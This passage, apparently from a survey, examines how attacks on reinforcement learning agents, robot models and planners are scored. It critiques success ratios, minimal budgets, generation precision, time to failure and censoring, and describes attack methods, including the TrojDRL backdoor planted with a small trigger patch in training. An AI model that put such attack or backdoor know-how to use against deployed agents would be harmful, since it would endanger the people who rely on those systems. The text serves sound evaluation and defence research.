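The success ratio *r*ₛ covers only the attacked steps, and *r*ₐ is the share of steps attacked. The long-term score is the scaled drop, except that it starts from the best possible return instead of the agent's clean return. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the total is a plain average. They illustrate it with three cases from Pong:

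| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps attacked | 56% | 15% | 4% |
| Success ratio | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Return | −9.38 | −8.69 | −11.44 |
| Short-term score | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Long-term score | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In case 1, the short-term score is 1.00 − 0.56 = 0.44. The return is 30.38 points below the maximum, and the range is 42, so the long-term score is 30.38 / 42 = 0.72. The average of the two scores is 0.58.

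The success ratio alone would be misleading here because it is lowest in case 3, where the attacker did the most damage with the fewest attacks. Multiplying it by the share of steps attacked gives the share of all steps on which the agent's action changed, which is 56%, 15% and about 4% for the three attacks. Li and colleagues are right that neither the return nor the success ratio shows these large differences.

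The average is harder to justify. With equal weights, disturbing one percentage point fewer of the steps raises the total as much as lowering the return by 1% of its range, which is 0.42 points in Pong. Disturbing 15% of steps instead of 56% therefore counts as much as lowering the return by about 17 points. An attacker who disturbed 15% of steps, changed the action each time and still let the agent win by 7.8 points would get a total of 0.58, the same as in case 1, where the agent lost by 9.4.

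More extreme attacks can tie as well, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell a harmless attack from a devastating one. Suppose an attacker changes a single action while the ball is far away, and the agent wins the game 21 to 0. The short-term score is almost 1 and the long-term score is 0, so the total is about 0.5. If another attacker changes every action and the agent loses every point, the short-term score is 0 and the long-term score is 1, so the total is again 0.5.

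The three Pong cases do not test the weighted average, because almost any weights rank them the same way. Case 3 has both the lowest return and the fewest attacks, so it comes first whatever the weights, and case 2 beats case 1 for any α above about 0.04. A defensible weight would have to reflect how much each additional attack raises the risk of detection. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to this by deriving its weight, also 0.5, from the assumption that a 20% tampering rate gives a 50% chance of detection. The author admits that this assumption is arbitrary, but anyone who has measured the detection rate can replace it.

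It can also be hard to tell from a total what an attacker did. Li and colleagues compare their method with a "uniform" attack, which they credit to Huang and colleagues and which scores 0.81 on Pong when combined with PGD. But Lin and colleagues describe Huang and colleagues' attack as disturbing every step, which would limit its short-term score to at most 0 and its total to at most 0.5. By the formula, a total of 0.81 requires disturbing no more than 38% of the steps, so the baseline must have been a different, sparser attack.

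### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead agents to a state the attacker chooses. They trained a separate network to predict the screen that follows a given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples new sequences that resemble those. After several rounds, it disturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. It plans again at the next step.

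Lin and colleagues generated targets randomly to avoid picking convenient ones by hand. They saved the game at ten points in an episode, played *H* random actions from each and recorded the resulting screen as the target. They then returned to each saved point and attacked the agent for *H* steps. An attempt succeeded if the Euclidean distance between the final screen and the target, normalised by the image resolution, was at most 1. They tested nine values of *H*, from 1 to 120.

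For targets up to about 40 steps away, the success rate was over 70% on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert, but not on Seaquest and Chopper Command. The paper's abstract gives the 70% figure without mentioning the limits to three games and 40 steps. Lin and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to enemies that appear at random, which made the predicted screens less accurate. The attacker had a poor plan in those two games, so the low rates don't show that the agents were hard to steer.

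The high rates are also hard to judge because Lin and colleagues plot only the attacked agents, with no baseline for comparison. A target one random action away looks almost like the starting screen, so an agent might get close enough to it without any attack. The sample may also be small. If they made one attempt from each of the ten starting points, a single success changes the rate by ten percentage points.

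In other tasks too, the success rate depends on how far the attacker has to lead the agent off course. When the attacker altered the agent's actions in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), it generally fell as the distance between the agent's goal and the attacker's goal grew.

In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to robot arms. They argue that lost reward is too crude a target for safety tests. In their example, an attacker who only wants to lower a coin-collecting robot's return will keep it away from the coins, while a more dangerous attacker would make it run into a bomb.

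In their method, one policy learns the attacker's desired behaviour from comparisons between pairs of recorded runs. In the experiments, a program supplied these comparisons instead of a person. An adversary then learns to disturb the victim's observations so that the victim acts like this policy.

The victims were SAC agents trained on tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot arm tasks. In one experiment, the attacker succeeded if the arm left an object within 5 cm of a target far from the intended one. In the other, the attacker had to make the agent do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it, and success was judged by Meta-world's own criteria. Each experiment covered eight tasks, and Bai and colleagues averaged each rate over 30 episodes. The figures below are means over the eight tasks, calculated from their results.

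| Attack | Object at the attacker's goal | Opposite task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD | 1% | 23% |
| SA-RL | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | 85% | 91% |

SA-RL trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which to push the policy, then calculates the disturbance by optimisation. The table shows the versions of SA-RL and PA-AD that had access to the true reward for the attacker's task, which RAT did not have. When SA-RL had to learn this reward from comparisons, as RAT does, its average success rates were only 13% and 14%.

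All the attacks were tested on the same agents, so a low success rate can simply mean that the attack was weak. In the Door Unlock task, the attack to move the object succeeded in 0% of episodes with PA-AD, 11% with SA-RL and 97% with RAT. Someone who tested only PA-AD might have concluded that this agent could not be steered.

RAT was not the best attack on every task. On Window Close, SA-RL moved the object to the attacker's goal in 99% of episodes and RAT in 72.5%. The standard deviation of RAT's success rate was 40 percentage points, close to the largest possible for a mean of 72.5%, which suggests that RAT almost always worked in some runs and rarely worked in others.

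A success rate of zero in these experiments means that the attacker never achieved the chosen outcome, but the arm may still have failed at its own task. Bai and colleagues' success table does not include how often the arm failed at its task.

### Failures that happen without an attack

Recent work on robots often reports task failures. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many of these models learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but researchers test attacks on them in much the same way as on reinforcement learning agents. A common test is LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

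In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), the attack success rate on LIBERO is the failure rate under attack, or one minus the share of tasks completed. This includes tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses the same definition but also lists the failure rate without an attack, which for the model π₀-FAST is 14.5% across its tasks and 31% on the Long tasks.

TMA-NES, one of the attacks compared, places a patch in the robot's view without access to the model's internals. Its success rate on the Long tasks is 46.1%, but 31% of episodes fail without any patch, and 41.4% fail with what the paper lists as a clean patch. The attack therefore raises the failure rate only 4.7 percentage points above that of a clean patch. The baseline hardly affects the conclusion about the paper's own attack, which makes every episode fail.

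*SABER* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the drop in the share of tasks completed. A further option is to divide this drop by the clean success rate, which gives the proportion of successes that the attack eliminated. With *S* for the share of tasks completed, the three versions are:

$$1-S_{\text{attacked}} \qquad\quad S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{attacked}} \qquad\quad \frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

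For TMA-NES on the Long tasks, the share of tasks completed falls from 69% to 53.9%. The attack success rate is 46% if it counts every failure under attack, 15% if it is the drop in the share completed, and 22% if it is that drop divided by the clean success rate. The drop cannot exceed the clean success rate, so here it could be at most 69% even if the attack always worked. This limit matters little in SABER, where every model completes over 90% of its tasks without an attack.

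Subtracting the baseline gives only the net effect. If an attack causes ten episodes to fail and ten others to succeed, the difference is zero. Running each starting position both with and without the attack would reveal these changes.

An attack that redirects a robot to a different task can also fail because the robot is unable to do what the attacker wants. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore reports how often the model, before the attack, completes its own task and how often it completes the attacker's task when directly instructed to. The attack success rate then covers only the cases that qualify as attackable. This excludes many failures unrelated to the attack, but the set of cases may differ between models, so their rates are not directly comparable.

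The failure rate without an attack also does not show whether the attacker's search for a harmful disturbance did more than random noise would. *BadWAM* tests this with noise that has the same limit ε on every pixel. The optimised attacks were consistently stronger, so the failures were not just the result of a slightly corrupted image.

All of these rates count a late finish as a complete success for the robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) adds a normalised rate in which a failure counts as 1 and a delay as a fraction, based on the number of steps with and without the attack and the maximum allowed. If this fraction is the delay divided by the largest possible delay, and the two invented agents have a limit of 100 steps, B would score 39%, because each of its episodes took 31 extra steps out of a possible 80. A would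 score 25%, with 20 percentage points from the pit and 5 from the short delays in its other four episodes. By this measure B looks worse than A, although B reached the goal every time.

### The smallest budget that succeeds

To measure a success rate, researchers fix the budget ε and count successful attacks. They can also fix the criterion of success and look for the smallest ε that meets it. Behzadan and Munir describe this smallest ε as a common measure of robustness to adversarial examples, although they consider the metrics in this field generally ad hoc.

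The two approaches contain the same information if every larger budget also works. Let εᵢ\* be the smallest budget that succeeds in episode *i*:

$$\text{success rate}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\varepsilon_i^* \le \varepsilon\big]$$

If the smallest budgets at which an attack succeeds in five episodes are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030, the success rate at ε = 0.005 is 60%. The median smallest budget is 0.004. Reporting only the minimum, 0.001, would describe the agent by its worst episode, and more episodes could lower that figure but not raise it.

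A larger budget never lowers an ideal attacker's success rate, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. Real attacks can do worse with a larger budget. FGSM, for example, always uses the full ε, so it may overshoot and fail at 0.02 after succeeding at 0.01. The smallest successful ε found in a test is only an upper limit on the true minimum, since a better attack might succeed with less.

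The smallest ε at which an attack succeeds also depends on what counts as success. When the agent has almost no preference between two moves, a tiny disturbance may be enough to change its action, so the smallest ε for changing an action can be close to zero even for an agent that still wins every game. The smallest ε that makes the agent lose is far more informative, but it takes more computation to find because each candidate ε must be tested over whole episodes.

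Behzadan and Munir also describe a proposal by Ogunmolu and colleagues that replaces the fixed limit with a penalty. The attacker may disturb the agent by any amount, but every disturbance incurs a penalty scaled by a factor ζ. At a very high ζ the best attack is to do nothing, and as ζ falls the attacks get stronger. Robustness is the inverse of the value of ζ at which the damage becomes unacceptable, so someone still has to decide how much damage is unacceptable.

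Papers that report the smallest ε that makes the agent fail should also report the share of steps attacked, because an attacker who can disturb only a few steps might need a larger ε than one who can disturb them all. If the agent already fails an episode without an attack, the smallest ε for that episode is zero.

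## Accuracy on path-finding and planning tasks

Researchers usually attack path-finding agents by adding obstacles to the grid map rather than noise to the observation. The agent still observes its surroundings correctly, but they have changed. The strength of this kind of attack depends on the number and size of the new obstacles, since there is no noise limit ε. A fair test also has to leave a route open.

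### Correct moves and completed paths

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural network with a built-in planning step. The network learns to give every square of the map a reward, then repeatedly passes values between neighbouring squares until a path of rising values leads around the obstacles to the goal.

Tamar and colleagues compared it with two ordinary networks on random maps that none of the three had seen before. All three had learned from examples of shortest paths. There was no attack, but the results on 28×28 maps show how much the choice of measure matters:

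| Network | Share of moves predicted wrongly | Paths that reach the goal | Average extra length of those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 0.11 | 97% | 0.086 |
| Convolutional network | 0.13 | 74.2% | 0.078 |
| Fully convolutional network | 0.09 | 76.6% | 0.08 |

The fully convolutional network predicted the most moves correctly but failed on almost a quarter of the maps. Tamar and colleagues explain that the value iteration network makes its errors on less important parts of the path. The last column is misleading too, because it covers only the paths that reached the goal. The ordinary networks look slightly better there, perhaps because they failed on the hardest maps, which are therefore excluded from their average.

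### Walls where the value rises fastest

In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) attacked A3C path-finding agents. At each step, the agent senses only whether there is an obstacle at its position, which directions are open and whether it has arrived. Chen and colleagues trained the agent on the original map and then tested it on the same map with a wall added.

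To place the wall, the attacker uses the agent's own estimates of how good each position is. These are low near the start and the obstacles and high near the goal. The attacker traces the line along which they rise fastest and fits a curve to it:

$$y = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_kx^k$$

The attacker then shifts this curve to each side until it touches the nearest obstacle, or the edge of the map if that side has no obstacles. Chen and colleagues call the strip between the two shifted curves the "gradient band". Walls across the band, one for each row and column, yield 2(*N* − 1) altered versions of a map with *N* × *N* squares, or 18 for the smallest map in the study and 198 for the largest.

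An attack succeeds if the agent misses the goal or takes too long. The paper combines the two conditions in one score:

$$F = \omega_1 \max(0,\, T-\tau) + \omega_2\, d$$

*T* is the time the agent took, τ is the limit for a normal run, and *d* is the distance between the goal and the place where the agent ended up. Any *F* above zero counts as a success. Generation precision is then the share of altered maps that succeed:

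$$\text{generation precision} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{M_{\text{total}}}$$

Chen and colleagues tested ten map sizes from 10×10 to 100×100 and reported averages over 1,000 random maps per size. Generation precision was highest on 20×20 maps, at 96.59%, and lowest on 100×100 maps, at 91.91%. The walls that failed stood close to the start or the goal.

The size of *F* is a poor guide to how serious an attack was. Chen and colleagues weight distance more heavily than time because they consider a missed goal worse than a delay. Their published examples of late arrivals are consistent with a weight of 0.25 for time and a limit of 30 seconds. Yet one agent that reached the goal after 109 seconds scored 19.75, while another that never arrived and stopped eight squares away scored 6.00. Generation precision avoids this problem by counting both as successful attacks, but it still depends on the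 time limit. Because the limit is in seconds, a faster computer could turn a successful attack into a failed one.

The percentages may also come from far fewer than 1,000 maps per size. An average over 1,000 maps could take almost any value, but six of the ten published figures match a whole number of successes among the walls on a single map, to the second decimal. For example, 94.44% on 10×10 maps is 17 out of 18, and 93.22% on 60×60 maps is 110 out of 118. For each size, the chance of an accidental match is below 2%. Chen and colleagues also mention finding only two failed walls at 20×20, but at a precision of 96.59%, the 38,000 walls on 1,000 maps would include about 1,300 failures. They may have reported medians, or used one map per size. With only one map per size, the small differences between sizes could easily be due to chance.

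The abstract contains another figure, 93.89%, which later writers have sometimes mistaken for a rate of detecting attacks. The study has no detector. Chen and colleagues retrained an agent on one wall that had defeated it and then tested it on the other successful walls for the same map. What they call "immune precision" is the share of those walls that the retrained agent withstood:

$$\text{immune precision} = \frac{I_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{success}}}$$

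The paper gives 93.89%, for 100×100 maps, as the lowest value, but its table lists 93.02% for 70×70 maps. Both figures are for an agent tested on the same map it trained on, with the same kind of wall. The agent may do much worse on a new map or with differently placed obstacles.

### Attacks on other planners

The survey *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes three similar attacks. It shares its first author with the A3C study.

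Xiang and colleagues (2018) attacked Q-learning, an older algorithm that keeps its estimated returns in a table instead of a neural network. They scored possible obstacle positions by four geometric features, including the distance to the agent's original path, and selected the ten highest-scoring ones. According to the survey, precision reached 70% on 28×28 maps with suitable settings. Comparing this best result after tuning with the lowest result of the A3C study would understate the A3C attack's relative performance.

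Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018) attacked DQN agents on maps of 16×16 and 17×17 squares. They looked for positions where neighbouring squares had different preferred directions and the agent only slightly preferred right over down, or down over right. The survey lists seven such positions on one map, and obstacles at six of them disturbed the path. The attack became less accurate as training went on, because an agent with enough training found a stable path despite the obstacle. A precision figure for this attack therefore means little without the agent's training time.

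Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked the value iteration network using three rules of thumb: an obstacle is more likely to change the planned path if it is near that path, near a turn and far from the goal. The attacker needs the map and the planned path but no access to the network's internals.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, used this method to produce 5,000 pairs of 28×28 maps. The maps in each pair differed by one obstacle. Wang and colleagues ran the network on both and sorted the results into four outcomes:

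| Outcome | What happens to the path | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached | It no longer reaches the goal | 1,632 | 32.6% |
| Forked | It takes a clearly different route | 204 | 4.1% |
| Detour | It goes around the new obstacle and otherwise changes little | 1,076 | 21.5% |
| Unchanged | It stays exactly the same | 2,088 | 41.8% |

The reported generation precision is 36.7%, with unreached and forked paths counted as successful attacks. It would be 32.6% if only missed goals counted, and 58.2% if any change in the path counted.

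The line between a fork and a detour is somewhat arbitrary. The written definition requires the two paths of a fork to be more than four squares apart both horizontally and vertically, and those of a detour to be at most four squares apart in both directions. Paths that are six squares apart in one direction and two in the other fit neither definition. In practice, Wang and colleagues labelled pictures of the paths and trained a classifier to tell forks from detours, with a test accuracy of 97%. A fork also may not slow the agent down, since passing an obstacle on the left may take no longer than passing it on the right.

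The formula for an unreached path is also flawed, because it compares the end of the new path with the end of the original path instead of with the goal. If the network failed on the original map and the new obstacle happened to lead it to the goal, the formula would count this as a successful attack. Such cases should be rare if Wang and colleagues' network was about as good as the one Tamar and colleagues tested, which reached the goal on 97% of maps.

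The figures of 36.7% for the value iteration network and over 91% for A3C come from different training and test conditions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the value iteration network is the more robust planner. The A3C agent was trained on a single map, received only its immediate surroundings as input, and faced a wall across its route. The value iteration network was trained on many other maps, received the whole map as input, and faced one extra obstacle.

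### The obstacles nobody tried

Generation precision measures how well an attacker chooses obstacles, but not how many of the possible obstacles the agent withstands or how much longer its path becomes. Suppose two more invented agents, C and D, each need 20 steps to cross a map, and an attacker can add an obstacle on any of 100 squares. An attack succeeds if the agent misses the goal or needs more than 40 steps.

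| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Squares where an obstacle would succeed | 9 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Obstacles the attacker tries | 10 | 10 |
| Obstacles that succeed | 9 | 9 |
| Generation precision | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all single obstacles the agent withstands | 91% | 40% |
| Result of a successful attack | goal in 45 steps | goal never reached |

The attacks on both agents have a precision of 90%, but D is far more fragile. The attacker found all nine of C's weak squares and only nine of D's 60. Random placement would have succeeded 9% of the time against C and 60% against D, so the attacker's method was ten times as good as chance against C but only one and a half times as good against D. Chen and colleagues report no results for randomly placed walls on their A3C maps, so it is unclear how much of the 91.91% comes from the gradient band and how much from agents that almost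 any wall would have stopped.

The average also may not show how the successes are spread over the maps. A precision of 50% could mean that half the walls work on every map, or that all the walls work on half the maps and none work on the rest. An attacker who can test walls in advance needs only one that works, so with this method they could succeed on every map in the first case but on only half the maps in the second.

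On small maps, researchers could avoid most of these problems by trying every square. A 28×28 map has at most 784 squares where an obstacle could go, and about 307,000 pairs of squares. If the agent always makes the same choices in the same situation, an ordinary computer could test every single-obstacle placement and find the exact share the agent withstands, the longest detour, and the worst result an attacker limited to one obstacle could cause.

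### Learned planners on changed maps

The four attack studies date from 2017 and 2018 and are now mostly of historical interest. Recent papers on learned planners also change the maps, but they do so at random or with a map generator. Their results come closer to showing how many ordinary changes a planner can handle, but reveal little about the most harmful one.

The planner in *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* (2026) solved every problem in two simulated maze tasks with new obstacle layouts. On a robot arm with seven joints, its success rate was close to that of BIT\*, a conventional planning algorithm, and it cut the planning time from 0.39 to 0.13 seconds. The paper also reports the share of generated paths that were valid, which was 87% for the arm. This figure is useful alongside the success rate because a planner that generates several candidate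 paths can solve a problem even if some of them fail.

*Beyond Specialization* (2026) covers navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning on several types of generated maps. Variety in the training maps mattered most for performance on new ones. A network without memory or route guidance scored 90.2%, against 96.8% for a slow conventional controller that followed routes from the search algorithm A\*. Mazes were the hardest maps for every agent. The agent trained on all map types ran out of time on 19.1% of mazes, which the paper attributes to its having learned to avoid collisions but not to commit to a long detour. A success rate alone would not distinguish these timeouts from collisions.

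A changing map can also reverse the ranking of two planners. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) compares strategies for finding food on a grid where barriers move and the agent's movements are unreliable. In the main test, agents that remembered a successful path did worse than agents that mostly headed straight for the food. With fixed barriers and reliable movement, the agents that remembered a path did better, averaging 39 against 70 (lower is better). An agent that kept a map of where barriers probably were did better still, at 18, and also coped better with change than the agents that remembered a path.

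Generation precision may not suit the newest designs. *UPath* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the remaining distance to the goal, and a conventional search algorithm uses the estimate to decide where to look next. Given enough time, a complete search would still find any open route even if an added obstacle badly misled the network. The attack would cause extra searching or a longer path, but its precision would be zero if only a missed goal counted as a success.

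## Steps per episode and time to failure

The number of steps in an episode is easy to record, but whether a high number is good depends on the task. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step it survives, so the step count equals the return. For a robot moving towards a goal, extra steps mean a detour or a delay. In Pong, episode length alone is almost useless, because a short game may be a one-sided win or loss.

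Average episode length can mislead even in navigation. In the first invented example, agent A averages 21 steps under attack and 20 without, so it looks almost unaffected. Its fall into the pit improved the average by ending that episode after 5 steps. Agent B averages 51 steps and looks badly affected, although it reached the goal every time.

Splitting the count by outcome repairs this. If *T*ᵢ is the length of episode *i*, 𝒮 the set of successful episodes and ℱ the set of failed ones, then:

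$$\text{steps to success} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S} T_i \qquad\quad \text{steps to failure} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal F} T_i$$

A takes 25 steps to succeed and 5 to fail, while B takes 51 to succeed and never fails. These figures must be reported with the failure rate, because A's steps to failure would still be 5 if it had fallen into the pit every time. In tasks without a goal, such as balancing a pole, the usual measure is steps survived, the number of steps before the agent fails or the episode reaches its time limit.

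Some papers merge speed and success into one score. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), which is about training robots to navigate, uses this one:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{2T}{T_{\max}} & \text{if the robot reaches the goal} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that arrives on the last step allowed by the time limit, *T*max, scores −1, the same as one that crashes. With a limit of 100 steps, A averages 0.20 and B averages −0.02. With 200 steps, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.49, so changing only the time limit reverses which agent looks more robust.

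### How long a trigger takes to work

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave "time to failure" a narrower meaning in *TrojDRL*. They attacked agents during training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a certain pattern, called the trigger. Their trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. In the targeted attack, they rewarded the agent for one chosen action whenever the patch was present and punished it for any other. Adding the patch to 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) could be enough to plant the backdoor. In the untargeted attack, they rewarded random actions instead, which required adding the patch to more states.

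The tests used six Atari games and three measures. One of these, the performance gap, is the difference in performance between the backdoored agent and a normally trained one. For this measure, the trigger appeared in every state except about two at the start and after each lost life, so that the agent could get the game going. Otherwise, an agent stuck on the wrong action might never have served the next ball.

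The percentage of target actions is another name for the chosen-action rate. When the trigger was present, agents with a targeted backdoor took the attacker's target action 99% to 100% of the time. This measure doesn't apply to the untargeted attack, which has no target action.

Time to failure covers both versions. Kiourti and colleagues picked a random state, inserted the trigger there and in every state that followed, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. They also counted the states to a lost life without the trigger. These are the means for Breakout, with standard deviations in brackets:

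| Agent | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor, attacker could change actions in training | 24 (12) | 660 (472) |
| Targeted backdoor, attacker could change only states and rewards | 26 (12) | 621 (463) |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 (14) | 741 (549) |
| Normal training | 723 (371) | 613 (364) |

Without the trigger (right-hand column), the backdoored agents survived about as long as the normal one, so the trigger, rather than generally poor play, caused their early failures. The normal agent lasted longer with the patch than without it, but the difference is less than a third of either standard deviation, so there is no reason to think the patch helped.

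The table can't show which backdoor is most harmful, because all three attacks are close to the fastest failure Breakout allows. Kiourti and colleagues point out that about 20 states pass between two hits of the ball, and that the agent cannot lose a life until the ball comes back down. The same backdoor would probably have a shorter time to failure in a game where mistakes have consequences sooner. The count is also based on an attacker who shows the patch in every state. An attacker who showed it only as the ball approached might disturb far fewer states.

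The definition fits less well when the trigger is a sequence. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a series of moves by an opponent, and treats the pixel patch as a special case in which the trigger is one step long. The agent starts to fail only after the opponent completes the series, so the number of triggered steps may be little more than the length of the series. Counting the steps from the end of the trigger to the failure would be more informative.

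Time can also distinguish attacks that have the same failure rate. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tests jamming attacks on a simulated drone, and every attack produced a failure rate of 100%. On the paper's time-based measure, where lower is better for the attacker, a learned attacker scored 0.47 to 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for jamming at regular intervals and 1.75 to 1.86 seconds for a simple greedy rule.

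Papers can define "step" differently, so their step counts are not always comparable. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "steps-to-failure" is the number of PGD iterations an attacker needs to fool an image classifier, which is unrelated to episode length.

### Wrong turns and timeouts

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* separates steps to success from steps to failure. A reward machine represents a task as a set of stages and moves to the next stage when a certain event occurs, such as the agent pressing a button. The attacker hides or invents reports of these events. The tests used three tasks on a small map of rooms, with 1,000 episodes per agent and a limit of 500 steps per episode. Without an attack, every agent succeeded in every episode, taking an average of 35.8 steps in Cookie World, 65.0 in Keys World and 18.6 in Symbol World.

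For all three tasks, the study recorded the success and failure rates, the steps to success and the tampering rate, which is the share of event reports that the attacker changed. It recorded steps to failure and the average reward in failed episodes only for Symbol World. In the other two tasks, an agent can fail only by running out of time, so the steps to failure would always be 500 and the average reward 0. In Symbol World, an agent can also fail by collecting the wrong symbol, which gives a reward of −1.

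The average number of steps and the average reward in failed episodes show how the agents failed. When random false events corrupted half of the reports in Symbol World, 7% of episodes failed, after 22.6 steps on average and with a reward of −1, because the agents collected the wrong symbol. When the attacker instead hid the reports of which room the agent was in, up to 70% of episodes failed, all at step 500 with a reward of 0, because the agents were stuck. If half the failures had come at step 20 with a reward of −1 and half at step 500 with a reward of 0, the average of 260 steps would match neither group, but the average reward of −0.5 would show that both kinds of failure had occurred.

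Counting steps to success can miss severe damage. In Cookie World, hiding the room reports made 80% of episodes fail, yet the successful ones took about as long as successful episodes without an attack. The published figure is 80.00% for ten agents, so eight of them may have failed in every episode and the other two in none.

The author also combined the failure rate and the tampering rate into an impact score:

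$$\text{impact score} = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{\text{failure rate}}}{\text{tampering rate}+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

An attack that makes every episode fail with 20% tampering scores 0.71, about the same as an attack that makes half the episodes fail with no tampering. The highest score in the study is 0.81, for an attack in Keys World that made 66.4% of episodes fail by changing 0.13% of the event reports.

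The 0.13% rate is less remarkable than it looks because failed episodes are long. A failed episode lasts 500 steps, so one changed report is 0.2% of the total. In a normal episode of 65 steps, it would be 1.5%. An attacker would get the published rate by changing one report in each failed episode and none in the others. An attack that causes timeouts therefore lowers its own tampering rate, so it scores better both for causing failures and for changing a smaller share of reports. Counting changed reports per episode would avoid this problem.

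The result also comes from a single agent, because the other nine trained the same way had not learned the task well enough to be useful. Ten agents given extra guidance in training failed in at most 4.3% of episodes when the attacker used the same timing.

### Episodes that outlast the test

If an agent has not failed when the test stops at step 1,000, its time to failure is known only to be more than 1,000 steps. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. This is common in robustness tests because good agents often reach the step limit. For example, any two agents that balance the pole for all 500 steps of CartPole get the same score, even if one could have continued longer than the other.

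Suppose two more agents, E and F, have to keep a walking robot upright for as long as possible. Each agent makes five attempts of up to 1,000 steps each.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 100, 200, and three times at least 1,000 | 500, 600, 650, 700, 850 |
| Average, with unfinished runs counted as 1,000 | 660 | 660 |
| Average, with unfinished runs left out | 150 | 660 |
| Still upright after 300 steps | 60% | 100% |
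| Still upright after 900 steps | 60% | 0% |

Counting unfinished runs as 1,000 makes the agents look equal, and leaving them out lowers E's average by dropping its best runs. With a limit of 10,000 steps, F would still average 660, but E could average up to 6,060. The last two rows are points on a survival curve, which plots the share of runs still going after each step. E sometimes falls early but otherwise reaches step 1,000, while F reliably lasts 500 steps but always falls before 1,000. Neither curve shows what happens after step 1,000.

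If all unfinished runs stop at the same limit, drawing the curve only takes counting. If they stop at different times, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) applies to the lifetimes of machines:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the number of runs that fail at step *t*ⱼ, and *n*ⱼ is the number still going just before it. Suppose a computer fault had stopped one of E's three long runs at step 150. At step 100, one of five runs fails, so the estimated survival rate is 80%. At step 200, one of the three remaining runs fails, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 40%, and counting it as a survivor would give 60%.

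The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the agent was to failing. If a tester stops runs that are clearly about to fail, the curve will be too optimistic.

The figure of 660 is still usable if it is labeled as the average number of steps survived out of the first 1,000. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) calls this kind of average a restricted mean survival time. Over the first 500 steps, E averages 360 and F averages 500, so the comparison depends on the chosen horizon.

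Censoring also affects tasks with a goal. *OSCAR* (2026), a robot navigation study, counted any run that had not reached the goal after 3,600 seconds as 3,600 seconds when averaging time to goal. It attributes one method's poor average to this large limit. A longer limit would have raised that average further, even if the robot had reached the goal in the extra time.

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots that place objects, instead plots the share of placements completed by each point in time. It treats timeouts as censored because the robot was still working when the test stopped. Hard failures keep the curve below 100%. On this plot, agent A's curve would reach 80% at step 25 and stay there, and agent B's would reach 100% at step 51. Treating timeouts as censored may be too generous to agents under attack. Some of the reward-machine agents spent all 500 steps in their starting room,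 and more time would probably not have helped them.

### Collisions and near misses

The most important failure in driving is a collision, usually measured by the collision rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one collision. This rate depends on how long the episodes last. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, tested three types of driving agent in the simulator CARLA, and none collided in 30 runs without an attack. Each run lasted at most 250 steps of 0.1 seconds, so each agent drove for no more than 12.5 minutes in total. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) instead counts a robot's collisions per 10 metres, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare.

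Collision counts can miss an attack that stops the car, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore reports the share of the route completed and how often the car stalled, left the road or ran out of time. These figures distinguish an attack that stops the car from one that steers it off the road.

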